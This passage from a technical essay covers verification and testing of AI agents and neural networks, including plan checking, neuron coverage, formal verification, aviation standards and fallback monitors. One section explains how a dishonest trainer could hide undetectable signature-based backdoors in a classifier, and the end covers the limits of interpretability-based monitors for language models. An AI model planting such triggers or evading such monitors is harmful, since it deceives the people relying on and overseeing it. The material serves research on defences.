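One remedy is to restrict the language in which agents write plans. Each step must be an action from a fixed list that excludes vague actions such as "resolve the problem". Each action has a complete list of outcomes, and retries have a limit. An ordinary program then follows the plan's graph and calls the language model only for the decisions that the plan leaves to it. A model checker can read such a plan directly, which removes the risk of mistranslating it, although somebody still has to state the goal correctly.

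Oota and colleagues tested programs that enforce the structure of a plan. These programs raised the success rate from 48% to 92% on household tasks in a simulator and from 36% to 44% on software issues, compared with putting the plan in the prompt. Part of the larger gain may come from their "search" method, which did best on the household tasks. It carries out several plans independently and keeps the best result, which isn't possible when the plans would change the only copy of a shop's orders.

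The drawback of a restricted language is that engineers must define every action and its outcomes in advance. The agent cannot use a sensible repair that they left out, and the guarantee does not cover any outcome they omitted.

Rechecking after each replan restores the guarantee for the new plan. The check must start from the current state, because the agent may already have moved the licence or filled half the disk. If the plan is in a restricted language, rechecking may add only the checker's running time, which was seconds for the Remote Agent's small model but can be vastly longer for a large one. If a language model has to translate the plan each time, every recheck adds another chance of a wrong translation. The system may also have to wait for the result while the disk continues to fail.

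The third remedy is a default safe stop, a branch that runs whenever the plan doesn't cover an outcome, a check fails or time runs out. It weakens the goal from "the shop is running on the spare" to "the shop is running on the spare, or all the orders are safe and an engineer knows about the problem". A strong plan for the weaker goal may exist even when none exists for the original. The Remote Agent had such a stop. A single command from the ground or from the spacecraft's own fault protection would switch it off completely.

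A safe stop needs a reliable trigger, which a silent failure does not provide. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) creates one by testing each tool result against a rule that every correct result must obey. For example, the number of samples a database reports as human and male, plus the number that are human and not male, must equal the number that are human. The numbers will not add up if the database has ignored the condition "male". Of 15 public research databases, 11 ignored a condition in this way when a request contained some plausible mistake or something similar.

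Warning models about a faulty result prevented far fewer wrong answers than withholding it. In runs with faults, seven language models gave wrong answers 74% of the time without protection, 70% when the system warned them that a result had failed the test, and 1.7% when it withheld the result. On three newer GPT-5.6 models, the full system reduced wrong answers from 70.2% to 0.5%. Warnings seem to work better if the agent has another way to get the data. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) tested warnings that named the violated rule and the tools that could help, using 80 difficult ToolMaze tasks with silent failures. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) reports that these warnings raised success from 10.9% to 28.1%.

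Withholding results leaves some tasks unfinished. With faults in a quarter of tasks, the system that Dip and colleagues built answered 67% of tasks, and 3.3% of those answers were wrong, compared with about 25% without the system. The system also sends extra queries for every result it tests, and it cannot detect a fault that leaves the numbers consistent. On types of fault it was not designed for, withholding reduced the share of wrong answers only from 61.1% to 24.5%.

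Stopping can itself do harm. If the agent stops after it has moved the licence but before the spare is running, the shop has no working server. Engineers can also use the model checker to check that the stop branch leads to a safe state from every point in the plan. They also need to trigger the stop on real equipment at each of those points, since it may be the branch that runs least often.

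## Learned components that have no branches to cover

Engineers can test a stop branch because its code specifies the condition that triggers it and the actions that follow. A learned component gets its behaviour from training instead of written rules, so it may contain no such condition. For example, a neural network that steers a car may react badly to fog, but its code has no branch for fog, so a coverage report cannot list one as untested.

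The code that runs a neural network is short and repetitive. It multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds up the results, applies a simple function to the sum and passes the outcome to the next layer, which does the same. Nearly every input runs the same lines. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) measured this on 15 networks that recognised images, steered cars or detected malicious software. Ten random inputs ran every line of code for all 15 networks, and a single input was enough for most of the networks. How a network reacts to fog, for example, depends on its weights, which a coverage tool treats as data.

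### Neuron coverage

Each neuron in a network computes a weighted sum. Many networks then apply a function called ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A neuron that outputs zero has no effect on the next layer. Pei and colleagues therefore proposed neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold in at least one test. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) likens it to statement coverage. The ten inputs that ran all the code reached at most 33% neuron coverage, and at most 1.5% on three networks that classify photographs.

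The measure assumes that each neuron responds to its own feature of the input, so that an inactive neuron indicates an untested rule. Pei and colleagues found some support for this in a network that reads handwritten digits. Each image activated about 84 of the network's 268 neurons. On average, two images of the same digit shared 74 active neurons, and two images of different digits shared 46.

DeepXplore also generates tests. Nobody has labelled the images it creates, so it runs several networks trained for the same job and treats a disagreement as a likely error. It starts from an input on which the networks agree and calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect their outputs. It then changes the input to push one network's output away from the others' and raise the output of an inactive neuron, and repeats this until the networks disagree. One steering network correctly turned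 left on a picture of a road, but turned right, into the guardrail, on a darker copy. DeepXplore found between 789 and 2,000 disagreements for each network from 2,000 starting inputs. It cannot find a mistake that all the networks share, which is the weakness Butler and Finelli identified in running several versions of a program together.

The search for disagreements probably deserves more of the credit than neuron coverage does. In three experiments on handwritten digits, adding the coverage goal raised neuron coverage by just over one percentage point and reduced disagreements by 10% to 14%. Pei and colleagues consider this a good trade because the inputs became more diverse, but they measured diversity as distance from the starting image, and that distance can grow even if every image changes in the same way.

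The score also depends heavily on the threshold. With a threshold of 0.75 and outputs scaled from 0 to 1, a full test set of 10,000 images covered between 58% and 84% of the neurons in three digit-reading networks. But *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2018) states that a few inputs from the training data can be enough to reach 100%. A lower threshold probably explains most of the difference.

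### An adaptation of MC/DC

If a few images can activate almost every neuron, a stricter criterion has to look at how neurons affect one another. Sun and colleagues adapted MC/DC by treating each neuron as a decision and the neurons that feed it as its conditions. Their sign-sign coverage requires, for each pair of connected neurons, two tests that meet three demands:

- The earlier neuron switches between on and off.
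- Every other neuron in its layer stays as it was.
- The later neuron switches too.

Part of the small network that Sun and colleagues use as an example can be written as four formulas, with *x* and *y* as the inputs:

*a* = ReLU(4*x* + *y*)

*b* = ReLU(−2*y*)

*c* = ReLU(*y* − *x*)

*d* = ReLU(2*a* − 7*b* + *c*)

Two tests, (0, 1) and (0, −1), activate all four neurons, giving full neuron coverage. Sun and colleagues give the two tests below for sign-sign coverage of the pair *a* and *d*. The table shows each neuron's sum before ReLU, and a neuron counts as on if its sum is zero or more.

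| Input (*x*, *y*) | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0) | 0.4, on | 0, on | −0.1, off | 0.8, on |
| (0, −1) | −1, off | 2, on | −1, off | −14, off |

The tests meet the criterion because neurons *a* and *d* switch off while *b* and *c* stay on or off as before, but *a* did not cause *d* to switch off. Losing *a*'s contribution lowers the sum for *d* only from 0.8 to 0, which still counts as on. The sum becomes negative because *b*, which has a weight of −7, rises from 0 to 2. Unlike a condition that stays true in MC/DC, a neuron that stays on can change its output by any amount between tests, so holding the other neurons' states fixed does not isolate the effect of one.

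Sun and colleagues recognise that on and off states do not capture everything, so they add three criteria that use changes in value. One of these, value-sign coverage, requires a pair of tests in which no neuron in the earlier layer switches, a chosen neuron or group of neurons changes by an amount the tester considers significant, and the later neuron switches. The tester has to choose that amount without guidance from a specification.

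The number of neuron pairs is another difficulty. Two fully connected layers of 1,000 neurons each have a million pairs, and a tool may have to compare every test with every other test to see which neuron pairs are covered.

### Whether these criteria find errors

Most studies of neuron coverage use adversarial examples as a substitute for bugs. An adversarial example is an input altered too slightly to matter to a person but enough to change the network's answer. Li, Ma and colleagues argued in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) that earlier tools had found errors because they searched for adversarial examples, not because they raised coverage. The paper reports no strong correlation, on natural inputs, between a test set's coverage and the number of inputs the network got wrong. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for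 Deep Neural Networks* (2019) states its main finding in its title.

In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues modified existing methods of creating adversarial examples to raise neuron coverage as well. Increasing coverage exposed fewer errors, made the images less natural, and concentrated the wrong answers in fewer categories.

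*Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) reports a small experiment in which the MC/DC-like criterion, sign-sign coverage, did no better. The experiment compared the coverage of 200 test sets of 1,000 images each with their share of adversarial examples. The correlation was −0.54, so sets with more adversarial examples tended to have lower coverage. The criterion took too much computation to include in the main study, and the experiment covered only one network and one kind of attack.

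Adversarial examples are also an imperfect substitute for the errors that matter in an emergency. A thousand of them may exploit the same weakness in slightly different ways, and a test set full of them may contain no unusual situations. These studies show that coverage is a poor guide to adversarial errors, but not whether coverage could help find situations missing from the training data.

Defenders of coverage have replied either by measuring something closer to a network's reasoning or by claiming less for coverage and using it as a measure of variety. *NPC* (2022) takes the first approach, extracting a graph of a network's decisions and measuring how many paths through that graph the tests have followed. A study of language models gives the second approach some support.

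Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, tested seven coverage criteria on language models with 12 million to 7 billion parameters. They made small changes to 5,000 texts that a model had classified correctly. For instance, when a model judged whether two questions had the same meaning, misspelling "How" as "Htow" left its answer unchanged, but misspelling "medicine" as "medicwne" reversed it. The researchers then compared how much coverage rose when they added altered texts that changed the answer with how much it rose when they added those that did not.

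One criterion counts neurons whose output goes outside the range seen in training. On decoder-only models, the type behind most chatbots, the harmful changes raised this measure by 22.1 percentage points and the harmless changes raised it by 21.6. Across all the criteria, the average difference was about 0.3 points. Coverage rose almost entirely because the texts were new, rather than because the model got them wrong.

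The criteria were better at measuring variety. In 26 of 33 configurations, coverage rose as expected with more varied texts, and in 30 it rose as expected with a more even mix of categories. Using coverage to guide test generation produced 3% to 5% more adversarial examples. Ren and colleagues conclude that developers should weigh these modest benefits against the computation required, which grows with the size of the model.

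Coverage is useful under DO-178C because engineers can trace an uncovered line back to a requirement. Neuron coverage would lack this use even if it predicted errors well, because no requirement corresponds to an individual neuron. An engineer who learns that a neuron has never been active cannot tell what to test next or whether the inactivity matters.

### Splitting and bounding the on-off patterns

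Formal verification avoids having to choose tests by reasoning about all inputs in a region at once. It relies on each ReLU neuron being either on or off. Once these states are fixed, each output of the network is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, a formula that is easy to analyse. A network with *n* ReLU neurons has up to 2<sup>*n*</sup> on-off patterns, each with its own formula, and these patterns are the network's closest equivalent to paths through a program.

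The first three neurons in the example above could have eight patterns, although only six occur apart from boundary cases. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that the sum 2*a* − 7*b* + *c* never exceeds 10 when *x* and *y* are between 0 and 1. A solver first bounds each neuron separately. In this region *a* is at most 5, *b* is always 0 and *c* is at most 1, so the sum cannot exceed 2 × 5 + 1 = 11. That bound is too loose because *a* and *c* do not reach their maximums at the same input.

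The solver therefore splits the problem according to whether *c* is on:

- If *c* is off, the sum is 8*x* + 2*y*, which is at most 10.
- If *c* is on, the sum is 7*x* + 3*y*, which is at most 10.

The property holds for every input in the region, and the proof needed two cases instead of eight because the bounds had already settled *a* and *b*. If a bound is still too loose after one split, the solver splits on another neuron, or cuts the input region into smaller pieces, until it has proved the property, found a counterexample or run out of time.

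The standard early test of this approach was ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its advice came from a very large table, and researchers trained 45 small networks to reproduce it in much less memory. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons and therefore up to about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> patterns. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues checked ten properties of these networks. One is that the network must not report that the way is clear when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. The paper also proved that checking such properties is NP-complete in general, so researchers do not expect to find a method that is fast on every network.

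The original checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools have now settled all 186 combinations of network and property, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. They proved 139 and found counterexamples to the other 47, so these much-studied networks violate the property being checked in about a quarter of the combinations.

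### The scale of verification in 2026

The competition's regular track had 3,373 problems in 24 groups, up from the 16 groups reported in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 problems (94%), proving 1,982 properties and refuting 1,182. The runner-up, which two people built in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code, settled 3,108.

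The winner's results on four groups show where the difficulty lies:

| Networks | Property | Settled |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, about 13,000 parameters each | rules for turn advice | 186 of 186 |
| Two sentence classifiers, about 4,000 parameters each | similar sentences get the same label | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Two photo classifiers, 2.5 and 3.8 million parameters | slightly altered photos keep their label | 160 of 200 |
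| Six photo classifiers trained to be easy to verify | slightly altered photos keep their label | 38 of 60 |

The last two groups are harder than usual because the people who proposed them filtered out easy cases or added hard ones. A network's size alone is a poor guide to difficulty. The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters, but some of its problems allow changes to only one pixel. The competition also includes two vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models but have only two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters each. The model that Ren and colleagues tested has 7 billion parameters, and even that is small by current standards.

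A verifier is also a program with rarely executed branches. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition gave at least one wrong or unsupported answer. The winner gave one, and a tool called Agate gave 955, many because of a bug introduced just before the deadline. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require each tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check, as proof assistants do for ordinary software.

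Many tools reason about exact numbers, but a computer rounds the result of each operation, and different machines may add the same numbers in a different order. A network can therefore violate a property in practice, by a tiny margin, even though a tool has proved it for exact arithmetic.

### Stability and correct behaviour

Most of the image problems concern local robustness. The engineer chooses an image and a small number ε, and the tool tries to prove that the network's answer stays the same for every image in which each pixel differs from the original by at most ε. With ε = 1/255, each colour value can change by at most one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255. A huge number of images fall within this limit, but a person could not tell them apart.

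Such a proof applies only to images close to the chosen one. Proofs around photographs of clear roads, however many there are, don't cover a lorry lying on its side across the carriageway. If an engineer has a photograph of the lorry and the network mistakes the lorry for a bridge, the tool may prove that the network makes the same mistake on all nearby images.

Training a classifier for easy verification makes its stability much easier to prove, but probably also makes it less accurate. One classifier trained this way labels 57% of its test images correctly, and is both correct and provably stable, for changes of up to eight steps, on only 35%.

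ACAS Xu is easier to specify than a network that takes images, because its five inputs have physical meanings, such as the distance to the other aircraft and its speed. An engineer can describe a class of emergencies as ranges of these numbers and state what the network must not advise in them. Engineers can write similar rules about sensor readings for a Collins Aerospace network that predicts how long an aircraft part will last. Nobody knows how to do this for images, where a condition such as "there is an overturned lorry ahead" would have to be written as limits on pixel values.

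One way around this is to add a second network in front that draws images from a short description. In one VNN-COMP group, the inputs are the distance to a vehicle and four numbers that control the surroundings. The generator draws the scene, another network estimates the distance, and the property requires the estimate to be close to the input distance. This lets the engineer specify a meaningful property, but the proof covers only scenes that the generator can draw. If the generator's training photographs included no overturned lorries, it probably can't draw one, so the proof leaves out that emergency, just as a model of a disk may leave out a partial write.

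The sentence classifiers illustrate the opposite problem, since many of the failures found may be ones that no user could cause. One classifier is meant to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot. Another program first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the property requires the classifier to give the same answer everywhere in a box around the numbers for a sentence's paraphrases. The two best tools found counterexamples in 662 of 1,080 boxes, but each counterexample is a list of 30 numbers that may not correspond to any sentence.

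### Hidden triggers that testing cannot find

The rare failures described so far were accidents. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues considered a dishonest company that trains a network for a customer and hides a trigger in it. They proved two results under different assumptions.

The first applies to any classifier and uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. The company adds a small calculation that reads one part of the input as a message and another part as its signature, and changes the network's answer if the signature is valid. The company can slightly change almost any input so that it carries a valid signature. Nobody else can feasibly find an input on which the altered network differs from the original. This assumes that forging signatures is infeasible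 and that the customer can only run the network. A customer who could examine the weights might notice the extra calculation.

The second result removes that limit for some simple training methods. The company follows the method correctly on the customer's data but secretly chooses the numbers that should be random. Even with the full network and the training data, the customer cannot feasibly tell whether the network contains a trigger. The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems, related to those behind some modern cryptography, are hard to solve. It covers networks whose first layer is random and fixed, not the deep networks in common use.

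The same construction can defeat tests of robustness. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a company could deliver a classifier that nobody can feasibly distinguish from a robust one, even though the company knows how to find an adversarial example for every input. A sound verification tool would not wrongly certify such a network, but it would have to find a valid signature to disprove robustness, so with a well-chosen key it would run out of time.

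These theorems rule out a general method for detecting every trigger by testing or inspection, as long as the assumptions hold. They are not evidence that honest training produces such triggers. A customer can still reduce the risk by controlling the training, or by processing the network or its inputs in ways that disrupt a trigger without first detecting it.

### Aviation rules for machine learning

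DO-178C has no direct way to handle a neural network, because it calls for developers to trace each piece of code to a requirement. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* reviews why existing aviation standards "cannot be reliably used" for AI. Authorities and standards bodies have since begun to replace structural coverage with evidence about data, training and the conditions in which a network will operate.

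The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has the most detailed proposals. Its March 2024 concept paper describes a process called learning assurance. Developers first define the conditions in which the network must work, including unusual ones. They then show that their data represent those conditions, keep the final test data separate from the training data, estimate how well the results will carry over to new inputs, and test whether small disturbances change the output. They must also monitor the system in service. EASA turned much of this into a formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025 and took comments until February 2026. The proposal does not appear to have been adopted yet.

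This approach measures coverage of the data instead of the program. A developer of a landing aid might list ten factors, such as rain, light and the state of the runway, with four values each, which gives 4<sup>10</sup>, or about a million, combinations. Most data sets will have no examples of most combinations, and the missing ones will include many of the emergencies. The list is still useful because an engineer can understand "night, snow, failed runway lights" and collect or simulate examples, which nobody can do for an inactive neuron. But like a set of requirements, the list cannot reveal a factor that everyone forgot.

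The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in July 2024. The roadmap distinguishes systems that stop learning before they enter service from those that continue to learn, and proposes starting with low-risk uses. It is a plan of work and places no requirements on developers. The FAA expects much of the technical detail to come from industry standards.

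The main candidate is ARP6983, numbered ED-324 in Europe. A joint committee of SAE International and the European standards body EUROCAE began work in 2019. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft from 1 August to mid-September 2025. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a committee presentation to the FAA that month, gave June 2026 as the target for publication. The two bodies do not appear to have published the standard yet. EUROCAE also plans two reports for June 2027, one supporting the standard and one on gaps in its treatment of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error).

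Until these documents are final, developers have no settled equivalent of "100% MC/DC" to aim for, so each must agree with the authority on how much evidence is enough. The lack of a fixed target may not be a bad thing, given how poorly the obvious substitute has performed.

### Monitors with a verified fallback

Another approach leaves the network unverified and limits the harm it can do. Sha described the idea in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). A complex controller normally runs the system. A monitor checks whether the system is close to leaving the states from which a simpler, verified controller could still keep it safe. If it is, a switch hands control to that controller. The safety argument then depends on the monitor, the switch and the fallback, all of which engineers can write as ordinary code.

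The timing of the switch matters as much as the fallback. Suppose that a network drives a car at 20 metres per second and the fallback brakes at 5 metres per second squared. The stopping distance is

20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres

If the monitor runs ten times a second, the car may travel another 2 metres before the switch to the fallback. The proof must also assume that the network may do anything in that time. If the network may accelerate the car at 3 metres per second squared, the monitor must act when an obstacle is about 43 metres away. If it switched at 30 metres instead, the fallback would brake exactly as specified, but the car would still hit the obstacle at 10 metres per second.

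The switch and the fallback are rarely executed branches. The better the network is, the less often they run, so years of good service may provide almost no evidence that they work. But unlike the network, they have conditions to cover and operations that can be made to fail. Engineers can apply MC/DC to the decision that triggers the switch. In a simulator, they can replace the network's output with the worst possible command at every moment of a journey, much as SQLite's developers make each memory request fail in turn. A model checker can allow the network to produce any output, so a proof that the car stays safe holds whatever the weights are.

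That proof depends on assumptions about the world. On ice the car may brake at only 2 metres per second squared, and it then needs 100 metres to stop. The monitor also needs the distance to the obstacle. If that distance comes from a network that has failed to recognise the overturned lorry, the monitor will never trigger the switch. A separate sensor such as radar reduces this risk, provided the two don't fail in the same conditions.

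Returning control to the network is another seldom-tested step. If the monitor returns it as soon as the danger has passed, the network may cause the same danger again, and the car may alternate between the two controllers. If the fallback keeps control, it must drive the rest of the journey or at least stop the car somewhere safe.

Language models are harder to monitor in this way, because no formula like a braking distance marks the point at which a conversation or a series of actions becomes dangerous. Some monitors instead look for warning signs in a model's internal activity. A full explanation of how the model works would make these signs much easier to interpret, but Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) that such an explanation has proven difficult to produce. The team has had more success translating internal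 activity into text. Anthropic already bases some production monitors on such tools, but does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.
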